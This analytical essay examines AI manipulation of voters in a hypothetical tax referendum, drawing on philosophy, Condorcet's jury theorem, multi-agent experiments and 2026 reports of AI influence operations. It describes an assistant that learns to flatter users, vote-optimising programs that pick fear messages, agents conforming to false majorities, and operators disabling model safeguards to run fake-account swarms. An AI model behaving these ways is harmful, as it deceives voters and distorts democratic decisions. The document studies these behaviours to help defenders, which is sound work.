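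Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out pressure. A teenager who nags their parents for a new phone may not give them any false belief or inappropriate feeling. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This account is also incomplete, since the researcher in the drug trial puts no pressure on anyone.

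Joining the two definitions with an "or" covers most of the examples, but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Pressure probably doesn't always work this way, since a patient who takes a harmless drug to keep the doctor's goodwill may be making a sensible trade.

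### Influence that only has to work

Klenk identifies manipulation by how the manipulator chose the method. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. The test is whether they would have used the same method even if it had shown no reasons. The employee with the drinks clearly would have, and so would the researcher, who said "twice as long" because it brought in patients. Manipulation of this kind doesn't require lying, secrecy or a wish to harm.

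In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk applies the test to a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because those arguments win votes, and counts this as manipulation. In a similar case from Gorin, someone gives a friend two months of sound advice and honest arguments so that the friend will believe an outrageous lie at the end. Gorin's case is a convincing example of manipulation because of the lie. Klenk's is much less convincing, because the voters received good arguments they could check for themselves, and it is hard to see what they have to complain about.

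Campaigns generally choose their leaflets by what works, so many leaflets would count as manipulative under Klenk's definition. Klenk accepts that the definition covers a lot of ordinary life, including much of what sellers say to buyers and parents say to small children, and replies that manipulation isn't bad in itself. The position is consistent, but defenders who adopt the definition need a further test for deciding which manipulative messages to stop.

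### What the definitions imply for machines

Suppose three programs are used in the tax referendum. The first, an optimiser, tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones after which more people say they will vote no. It settles on messages that frighten parents late at night, though nobody asked it to use fear. The second, a selector, is a chatbot that says only true things about the tax but, like the slanted assistant that Nora trusted, leaves out the benefits on its operator's instructions. The third, an open campaigner, says that it is the No campaign's chatbot and is trying to win the user's vote. It then repeats that anyone who votes yes is letting their neighbours down.

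| Manipulation is... | Optimiser | Selector | Open campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reason (strict version) | No, if parents think about the messages | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Not by the program if it intends nothing; yes by an operator who meant to work on voters covertly | Yes, if it exploits users' trust and they can't easily discover the selection | No |
| Trickery | No, unless somebody meant to mislead | Yes, if the operator thinks the missing facts are relevant | Yes, if the campaign thinks the guilt is undeserved |
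| Pressure | Only if the messages make it costly to disagree | No | Yes |
| Careless influence | Yes, if the program counts as having an aim; otherwise its operator may be careless | Yes, if the operator chose the facts only for their effect | Yes, if the campaign uses guilt only because it works |

Every program is manipulative on some definitions and not on others. Truthfulness exempts the selector only from the definitions based on pressure or on bypassing reason, and openness exempts the campaigner only from those based on secrecy or on bypassing reason.

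The optimiser is the hardest case, because the definitions based on secrecy and trickery require an intention, which the program may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that such programs never manipulate. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that machines can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm describes their influence as "manipulation-like". Philosophers could also call a program manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from treating people that way.

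Human cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it.

Baron's description fits the optimiser's operator, who chose the goal and left the method to the program. Defenders can therefore hold the operator responsible without deciding whether the program manipulates. They can't hold anyone responsible in this way if nobody had a political goal, for example when developers train an assistant on users' ratings and it learns to flatter users' opinions. "Manipulation-like" seems the right term for this behaviour, and the sensible response is to repair the assistant, since there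 is no attacker to pursue.

Klenk thought that machines might be able to influence people only by manipulating them. Klenk argued that most machines could not understand causes, let alone what makes something a reason, so they could hardly aim to reveal reasons to anyone. This was before chatbots that discuss causes and reasons were widely used. The conclusion would class an assistant that gives a user an accurate explanation with the optimiser.

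Klenk's test is more useful when applied to training. If developers reward a program for every changed vote, it will learn to use whatever messages change votes, whether or not they give reasons, whereas rewarding accurate and relevant explanations requires the program to give reasons. An auditor can find out which the developers rewarded without settling whether the program has intentions.

### Steering that nobody can avoid

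The selector's operator could reply that every answer steers people. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that are meant to improve people's decisions, have long argued this way. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and there is some evidence that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. On this view, choosing an influence deliberately isn't manipulative, because some influence is inevitable.

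An operator may be unable to avoid influencing voters, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the influence that suits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example. Jones is on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview, and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. This isn't excused by the fact that he was bound to bump into people.

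The argument from inevitability shows that a defender can't demand answers with no influence. But an operator can often avoid pushing everyone in the same direction. Suppose a million voters ask a chatbot about the tax, and 51% vote no if it lists the costs first, but only 49% if it lists the benefits first. If it always starts with the costs, 510,000 vote no. If it chooses the order at random for each user, about 500,000 do. The order still influences individual voters, but the operator no longer gains 10,000 votes from it.

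Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to stop and think. They consider it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because this is meant to work without customers noticing, but add that it may still be justified if it does enough good.

### Whether manipulation takes away autonomy

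Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy", although many people assume that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument in two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their target's ability to choose, and usually rely on the target to make a choice. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject all manipulation. People who are falling in love conceal things and play on each other's feelings, and Buss thinks that romance may even require this.

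One reply to the first part is that autonomy also includes being able to achieve the ends one has chosen. If a false figure leads a voter who wants lower bills to vote for higher ones, the voter has made a choice but has lost some control over their life. The reply to the second part is that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as a little mystery in courtship, isn't the wrongful kind. This seems right about elections, since voters haven't agreed to let an operator they have never heard of manipulate them.

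Buss is right that a manipulated person can remain autonomous. Gorin describes a cafeteria manager who puts the most profitable food at the front of the line because people tend to take what they reach first. The manager manipulates some customers, but it would be odd to say they have lost their autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) conclude in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume that it does. Susser and colleagues disagree. They think manipulating people harms their autonomy even when it is for their own good, because it leaves them unable to understand why they acted.

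Defenders don't have to settle whether voters remain autonomous before they act. They can object to the optimiser because it lets one operator move thousands of votes with messages that need not contain any good reasons.

### Sorting two messages

Some philosophers have given up on a precise definition. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation has many typical features, such as deceptiveness and pressure, but that none of them is necessary and none is sufficient. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks that an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people are complaining about, and whether that feature is a problem. Defenders can take up Barnhill's suggestion by turning the definitions into questions:

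1. Does the message lie about a fact or about who is speaking? If so, stop it.
2. Does the sender hide an aim, or a way of selecting the content, that readers could not easily discover? If so, make the sender disclose it, and stop the message if they refuse.
3. Does the message threaten the reader with a cost for disagreeing, or keep coming after the reader has asked it to stop? If so, stop it.
4. Do the sender's instructions or records show that they left out facts they thought relevant, or stirred up feelings they thought unwarranted? If so, stop it.
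5. Did the sender choose the message only because it worked? If not, leave it alone. If so, the definitions conflict and the procedure gives no answer.

None of the questions concerns which side the message favours. Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for being too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices they thought irrational. A defender who infers manipulation from the way people vote would make the same mistake.

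Suppose a voter asks a general-purpose assistant what the tax will cost, and it answers, "About £140 a year for an average house." This is true, but it leaves out the clinic the tax would pay for. Nobody told the assistant to do that. Its developers rewarded short answers to the question asked because they are easier to use. This message passes the procedure. But if the operator's system prompt forbids any mention of the clinic, the same message fails the second question. It also fails the fourth if the operator thought the clinic was relevant. Software that reads only the message can't tell the two cases apart.

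The other message goes to parents at eleven at night. "If this tax passes, the school closes in June. Picture your daughter alone at the bus stop in the dark." The closure is real, and the No campaign has signed the message. A program chose it from 4,000 versions because it changed the most votes, and the campaign has published this and its reason for sending the message so late. The campaign's staff sincerely believe that parents should be afraid. The message passes the first four questions but not the fifth. It is manipulation by Klenk's definition, but not by Noggle's 1996 definition. More evidence about the campaign wouldn't settle whether it is manipulation, because the definitions differ on whether caring only about a message's effect is enough to make it manipulative. Nor can anyone measure whether the fear is out of proportion. Noggle concedes that there are no established criteria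 for which emotion suits a situation.

The premise that no agreed test separates an intrusion from a good argument therefore holds for messages like this one, which are accurate, signed and emotional, and were chosen for their effect. But Susser and colleagues, Noggle and Klenk all count lies about facts or about who is speaking as manipulation, so the premise does not hold for those. The thirty fake neighbours in Nora's village lied about who was speaking, and a defender can remove their accounts without first settling whether her vote was still her own.

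## Deciding what independence means for a whole group

Even if every voter chooses freely, a shared source can lead them all into the same mistake. Whether it does depends on the whole group, so nobody can find out by examining a single voter. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, began the mathematical study of this problem in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether the tax would force the school to close. He proved that the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows, provided that two conditions hold. Each voter must have the same probability p of being right, and p must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one person's error does not make another's more likely.

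If 10,001 voters are each right with probability 0.51, about 5,101 of them vote correctly on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually is from that average, is the square root of 10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 50. The majority is wrong only if 5,000 or fewer vote correctly, which is two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. The group is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with only about 58% for a group of 101 such voters.

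A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but that isn't enough to make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never meet still tend to be wrong together if the same thing influenced them. Its examples include a witness report they all heard, concepts they all use, and even noise or heat in the room. A chatbot they all consult has the same effect.

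### One adviser among 10,001 voters

If a share f of the voters follows one adviser and the rest still judge for themselves, all the followers are wrong when the adviser is wrong. The expected share of right votes in that case is 0.51(1 − f), which falls below half once f passes about 2%, or roughly 200 people. The last column of the table is for an adviser that is right nine times in ten.

| Followers | Majority right when the adviser is right | Majority right when the adviser is wrong | Majority right overall |
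|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 84% | 98% |
| 200 | almost always | 48% | 95% |
| 300 | almost always | 14% | 91% |
| 400 | almost always | 2% | 90% |

With 400 followers, the group is about as reliable as the adviser, and the other 9,601 voters hardly affect the result. Each follower made a sensible decision that raised their own chance of being right from 51% to 90%, but together they lowered the group's chance from 98% to 90%. An adviser with a large following can make the group less reliable even if it is better than the individual voters, because the group may already be better than the adviser. Small groups are different. If the 101 voters who are right 58% of the time all followed this adviser, they would be right 90% of the time.

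The 2% threshold is so low because these voters are right barely more often than a coin flip. For voters who are right with probability p, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p), which is 9% when p is 55% and 29% when p is 70%. Nobody knows p for a real electorate, since few ballot questions have answers that anyone can check later. The example also assumes that followers always obey the adviser. Experiments on one-to-one persuasion suggest how many people would follow the advice.

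### The effective number of voices

Most voters neither copy a source completely nor ignore it, so a defender needs a measure of partial dependence. Correlation, written r, is 0 when two people's judgements are unrelated and 1 when they always match. Suppose n people each estimate the cost of the tax, and their estimates all have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the estimates are independent, the variance of their average is the individual variance divided by n. If every pair has correlation r, it is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger. The correlated group's average is therefore as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent people:

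effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two voters' errors is r = 0.01, a million voters count as about 100 independent voters. Ten million also count as about 100, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. A correlation this small would be almost impossible to notice between two voters. If each is wrong 49% of the time, learning that one is wrong raises the chance that the other is wrong to about 49.5%.

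A single adviser can easily produce an average correlation of 0.01 between voters. This happens if a tenth of them follow an adviser about as accurate as they are, because the chance that two randomly chosen voters both follow it is one in a hundred. Spiro's human forecasters, whose errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, would count as at most three to ten independent forecasters, however many took part. The AI models in the same study, with a correlation of 0.77, would count as at most 1.3.

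The effective number describes how precise an average is, but it can mislead about majorities. About a hundred independent voters who are each right 51% of the time reach the right verdict 58% of the time. But if there are a million such voters and a tenth of them follow one adviser who is also right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 51% of the time, even though the effective number is still about 100. A defender therefore also needs to know whether the correlation comes from many weak influences or one strong one.

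### Influence that spreads through a network

People also influence each other indirectly, through friends of friends. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a group that learns this way finds the truth. In their model, each person starts with an estimate equal to the true figure plus an independent random error. In every round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, without correcting for information they hear more than once.

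Unless the network has separate parts or the estimates swing back and forth forever, everyone ends up with the same number. This number is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and a person's influence is the weight their starting estimate gets. People have more influence when influential people listen to them. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first person listens equally to the second and third, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Their influences are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

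Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its final estimate gets closer and closer to the truth. They proved that this happens if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows. If one person keeps an influence of 10%, a tenth of that person's starting error stays in everyone's final estimate, however many people join. They also proved that a society is not wise if a small group always gets some minimum share of everyone's attention, even indirectly.

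An assistant could easily be in that position. Suppose each villager gives 1% of their attention to the assistant and 99% to the village average. In each round, the assistant takes 9% of its new estimate from the villagers and 91% from its old estimate. Its influence is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%, whether the village has a hundred people or a million. If it never learns from the villagers, its influence is 100%, and everyone eventually adopts its figure.

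"Eventually" may be well after polling day, though. With an assistant that never learns, ten rounds of discussion bring the villagers only about 10% of the way to its figure. Real people can also stop listening to a source they catch in a mistake, while the model's weights are fixed. But the model's assumption that everyone starts with an estimate is too optimistic. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to people who start with no information, and finds that otherwise wise networks may end up using only a fraction of what their members know. Many voters have no opinion about a new local tax when they first hear of it, so the sources that reach them first may have more influence than Golub and Jackson's model implies.

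### People who face several AI agents

Several agents that run on the same model may provide little more information than one, but a person who sees five names may count five opinions. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested the effect of the number of agents by having 94 participants discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents that presented the same content. Groups of agents shifted opinions towards their position more than a single agent did. Five agents had no more effect than three, and more participants rejected what the five said. Song and colleagues point out that people can't judge accuracy from the number of agents, since anyone can set up several with the same data.

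Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, always used three agents and varied how many of them disagreed with the participant. Their 127 participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before a conversation and after each of its four rounds. Some participants faced opposition from all three agents throughout, and others from only one. For a third group, the opposition grew from one agent to three.

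On factual statements, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", unanimous opposition led to the largest changes of opinion. On questions of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, the size of the change didn't detectably differ between the three conditions. The larger changes on factual statements didn't reliably go in the agents' direction. On these statements, 46% of the participants who faced unanimous opposition changed sides at least once, compared with 26% of those who faced one opponent and 37% of those who saw the opposition grow, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Some participants suspected that the agents were following a script. The results are weak evidence that a crowd of agents can lead people to a chosen belief, though they do show that unanimity can unsettle people's beliefs about facts.

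Agreement between AIs can also be useful, provided that they make different mistakes. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 participants made predictions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main study they received advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five helped no more than three. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so five should have helped more. The advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, which may have reduced the benefit, and people may also struggle to combine so many opinions. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too much on advisers who strongly agreed, and that a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

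### Mixed groups of people and agents

In these experiments, the agents' positions were set in advance or came from fixed programs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, instead let people and agents influence each other in a description game. All 24 players in a group saw the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, players met a random partner, described the shape in one English sentence, and then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many were.

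The main comparison involved 79 people and agents that all ran on one model. Software measured how similar the players' final sentences were.

| AI agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final sentences | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Agents, though this could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | Humans |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | Humans |
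| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | Humans |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. A few agents helped people agree on a human description, a larger number disrupted agreement, and a large majority restored agreement around the agents' own descriptions. People and a few agents tended to settle on something like a sitting rabbit, whereas groups with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. People in the 18-agent groups agreed less with the final description than people in the three-agent groups, although their own sentences had moved towards it.

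Chen and colleagues report that when eight agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final shared words, adjusted for the number of players on each side. Equal contributions per player would give 50%, so each agent did roughly one and a half times as much as each human to spread the words that lasted. The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions, since they shared a model, and changed them less from round to round. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' model with a smaller, less consistent one, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

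These results are suggestive, but each condition was tested on only one group. Players in a group influence each other, so their 24 final sentences are not 24 independent observations. Two stubborn players might have kept the group with eight agents from agreeing. Only repeated games with many groups could establish the boundaries between regimes. The shape also had no correct description, so the game can show whose words the group adopts but not whether the group becomes less accurate.

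### Agents that follow one another

Asking many agents and counting their answers doesn't provide independent advice if the agents can see each other's answers. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

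For nearly all the models, one formula gave the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion:

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores them and chooses at random. With β = 3.75, a value that reproduces how quickly GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed, an agent has about an 82% chance of choosing the first opinion. Each agent that joins the majority makes the next one more likely to join, but no lasting majority forms if β is below 1.

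The majority force usually weakens in larger groups, so each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o, 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and more than 1,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 200 personal relationships that a human can maintain. The comparison is loose, since the agents had no relationships and only read a list. The models date from 2023 and 2024, although more capable models tended to reach agreement in larger groups.

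Those agents had no right answer to find. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two follow-up studies that are closer to a public decision. In one, models that always judged the length of a line correctly when alone began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line. In the other, a few agents that stubbornly held one opinion converted a whole population of agents to it, and the population kept that opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. A poll of that population would find near-unanimity but would not reveal that the removed agents had caused it.

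### People were never independent

One objection is that people's judgements have never been independent. Villagers in 1900 shared a church, a schoolteacher and often a newspaper, and more than 2% of a town read any popular local newspaper. If the adviser example shows that a chatbot endangers elections, it also shows that a popular newspaper does.

That is correct, so defenders can't aim to restore an independence that nobody had. But the number of sources makes a great difference. Suppose voters divide equally among 21 newspapers and vote as their paper advises. If each paper is right 70% of the time and the papers' errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If everyone reads the same paper, or if the 21 papers have different names and owners but all get their analysis from the same AI model, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues found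 that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, which suggests that counting brands would overstate the number of separate sources.

### Shared facts and open argument

True information also makes voters less independent. If the council publishes accurate accounts and everyone reads them, votes become more alike and the effective number of voices falls, but the voters are better informed. Preserving independence is therefore not a good reason to keep the accounts secret.

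Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examined this problem for courts. The jurors all see the same body of evidence, and the crime affects their votes only through that evidence. If it points to the wrong person in one trial out of twenty, even a million flawless jurors will convict the wrong person in that trial. Adding jurors can't prevent this error, but adding a separate line of evidence might.

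Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a jury theorem that allows for such shared circumstances. Under their theorem, large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time in nine elections out of ten, but a convincing forgery reduces this to 40% in the tenth. A very large electorate is then right in about 90% of elections. In the tenth election, extra voters only make the wrong result more certain, but teaching people to recognise forgeries could change it. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore argue that their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation. Both seem unnecessary in Condorcet's version, where a big enough crowd is almost infallible if each member is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

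Deliberation raises a further difficulty because people go to a village meeting to change each other's minds, and a rule that kept them independent would forbid the meeting. In Golub and Jackson's model, influence isn't harmful in itself. If everyone gives equal weight to everyone else, they all reach the average of the group's estimates in one round, and in a large group that average is very accurate. The danger comes from lopsided influence, though even that is sometimes deserved, as when the school's bookkeeper corrects a figure that 99 other people have been guessing at. The others can ask to see the books, and they should also be able to see the evidence behind an assistant's figure.

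### Riker's doubt about the will of the people

The jury theorem applies to questions with a right answer. Voters in a referendum also express what they want, and the political scientist William Riker doubted that a population has a single will about that. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he drew on another of Condorcet's discoveries, that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

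Suppose a village can keep its school, open a clinic or cut its tax, and its voters form three equal groups:

- One group prefers the school to the clinic and the clinic to the tax cut.
- Another prefers the clinic to the tax cut and the tax cut to the school.
- The last prefers the tax cut to the school and the school to the clinic.

Suppose voters are choosing between a school, a clinic and a tax cut. Two thirds prefer the school to the clinic, two thirds prefer the clinic to the tax cut, and two thirds prefer the tax cut to the school. If the chair holds a vote between the school and the clinic, then one between the winner and the tax cut, the tax cut wins. By starting with a different pair, the chair can make either of the others win. The result depends on the order of the votes, even though all the voters' preferences are clear and sincere. Riker concluded that election results can't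 be read as the will of the people, and that the value of voting lies in letting citizens remove officials they dislike.

If Riker is right, "protecting the will of the people" isn't a well-defined task. His argument has less force against a referendum with two options, which can't produce a circle, although somebody still had to choose the two options. The argument also doesn't cast doubt on individual preferences. Each villager in the example knows what they want, and an operator who changes those wants by deception wrongs the villagers whether or not their wants add up to a common will. Even on Riker's modest case for it, voting needs some protection, because citizens can't remove officials if one operator can decide who loses.

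### What is left to protect

A defender who gives up on complete independence and a single popular will can still keep one source from controlling the decision. The margin of victory can be used to measure how many voters a source would have to move to change the result. Suppose a million people vote and the tax loses by 520,000 to 480,000. If just over 20,000 No voters had voted Yes instead, the tax would have passed. An assistant with 500,000 users among the voters could therefore have caused the defeat by moving about 4% of them from Yes to No. If the margin had been ten times as wide, the assistant would have had to move about 40%. Defenders can estimate a source's reach before the vote and use persuasion experiments to judge how plausible a shift of the required size is.

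Auditors could also test whether the popular assistants make separate errors, by asking each one the same few hundred questions about the tax and recording how often two of them give the same wrong answer. A high rate would mean that voters who compare assistants get less of a check than they think. Rival newspapers and the council also need access to the answers so that they can correct errors before polling day.

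Voters also need to know how many separate speakers are behind an opinion. A synthetic consensus misleads them about this even on a question of values, where no answer is correct. The same problem arises when a person knowingly consults several AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and point out when they are repeating the same evidence. A voter who sees five agents agree could then find out that all five had read the same page.

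## Mapping how networked AI can reach a population

AI can reach voters in the tax referendum in several ways, including through fake accounts and chatbots. A defender's threat model will probably begin with fake accounts, since they most resemble an outside attack. But about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in the NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Someone could tamper with a chatbot or the text it learns from, but a chatbot can also mislead people without any tampering.

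### Swarms of fake accounts

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five features. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories. They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need little human oversight, and they can work across several platforms. Older bot networks lack most of these features. They repeat similar messages on a fixed schedule so that a platform's ranking software counts the repetition as popularity, but the repetition also makes them easier to detect.

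A government, political party or company could run a swarm, since private firms already sell coordinated influence operations cheaply and anyone can download a capable model. The operator needs accounts that survive the platform's checks, ranking software that rewards engagement, and voters who treat the number of people holding an opinion as evidence for it.

That habit is usually sensible. Suppose Nora has no idea whether the tax would close the school, and thinks each neighbour is right 60% of the time. If one neighbour says it will close, the odds go from even to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If three neighbours reach that view independently, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the probability rises to 77%. Thirty would make it almost certain, with odds of about 190,000 to 1. But if one campaign runs all thirty accounts and would have posted the same thing whatever the truth, Nora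 has learned nothing about the school and should still put the probability at 50%.

Real people don't calculate like this, and they may discount a crowd. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, five agents shifted opinions no more than three did, so a thirtieth account in Nora's village group probably adds little. A swarm could gain more by spreading the same opinion across communities that normally disagree. Schroeder and colleagues worry that the opinion would then seem to have support on all sides. People who believe it does then repeat the opinion themselves. Nora is then hearing it from real neighbours, so deleting the fake accounts won't stop it.

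Schroeder and colleagues argue that these harms are more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and less likely if people move to smaller online communities or rely more on accountable news outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act before disgusted users leave, though Schroeder and colleagues expect them to manage the problem rather than eliminate it.

The best-known earlier case is a reason for caution. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake Twitter accounts aimed at Americans. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If a referendum on a tax had a million voters and fake posts received 10 million views in the same proportions, about 10,000 voters would see 700 posts each and the other 990,000 would see about three each. If the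 tax then lost by 520,000 votes to 480,000, the campaign would have needed to switch 20,000 voters from Yes to No to cause the defeat. Switching all 10,000 heavily exposed voters would have supplied only half that number.

Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and speed limits that held back human operators. They add that the Russian operation also aimed to spread distrust, so its lack of effect on opinions doesn't prove that it failed entirely. AI makes it cheap to write more posts, but posting ten times as much to the same 10,000 people doesn't reach anyone new. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to widen a campaign's reach by mapping social networks and finding receptive communities. Nobody has yet shown a swarm of agents doing this to an electorate.

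Some uses of a swarm don't require persuading many people. Thousands of AI-run accounts could harass a politician or journalist in what looks like a spontaneous outcry, and the target may have withdrawn from public life by the time the platform works out that it is fake. In a local referendum on a tax, perhaps a dozen people argue for it in public, and silencing three of them would change the debate that everyone else hears. An operator may even welcome exposure, because once people know that some accounts are fake, they start to doubt real ones, and anyone can dismiss an opponent as a bot.

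### What investigators found in 2026

The closest thing to a working swarm came to light in September 2026. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported for the *New York Times* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from freely downloadable Chinese models. In these campaigns, which Frenkel and colleagues call "crude", hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent this.

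One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 AI-powered accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israeli elections, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation (2026). The firm denies running influence campaigns and says it was testing how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments did little to raise engagement. If so, getting and keeping accounts was harder than writing posts.

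A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation. Their assessment is compatible with the newspaper's findings. The reported campaigns had three of the five features: they coordinated, needed little oversight and used several platforms. It is less clear that their accounts remembered earlier exchanges or adapted to replies, and there is no agreed threshold for "at scale".

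OpenAI described two mixed operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), and Antoniuk summarises both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). In the Russian operation, the operators used an invented person to run a research centre in Latin America, where local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of its impact scale, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

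The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The comments looked more like the work of a swarm than the articles did, but they were less successful than the articles, which had got past human editors. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

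Other company reports from 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Anthropic described nine influence operations, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere, in a report that the radio station WDBO covered in September. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them to push one political view for a week. Anthropic points out that an AI company may see an operation while its operators are still building it, before a social network has any posts to examine.

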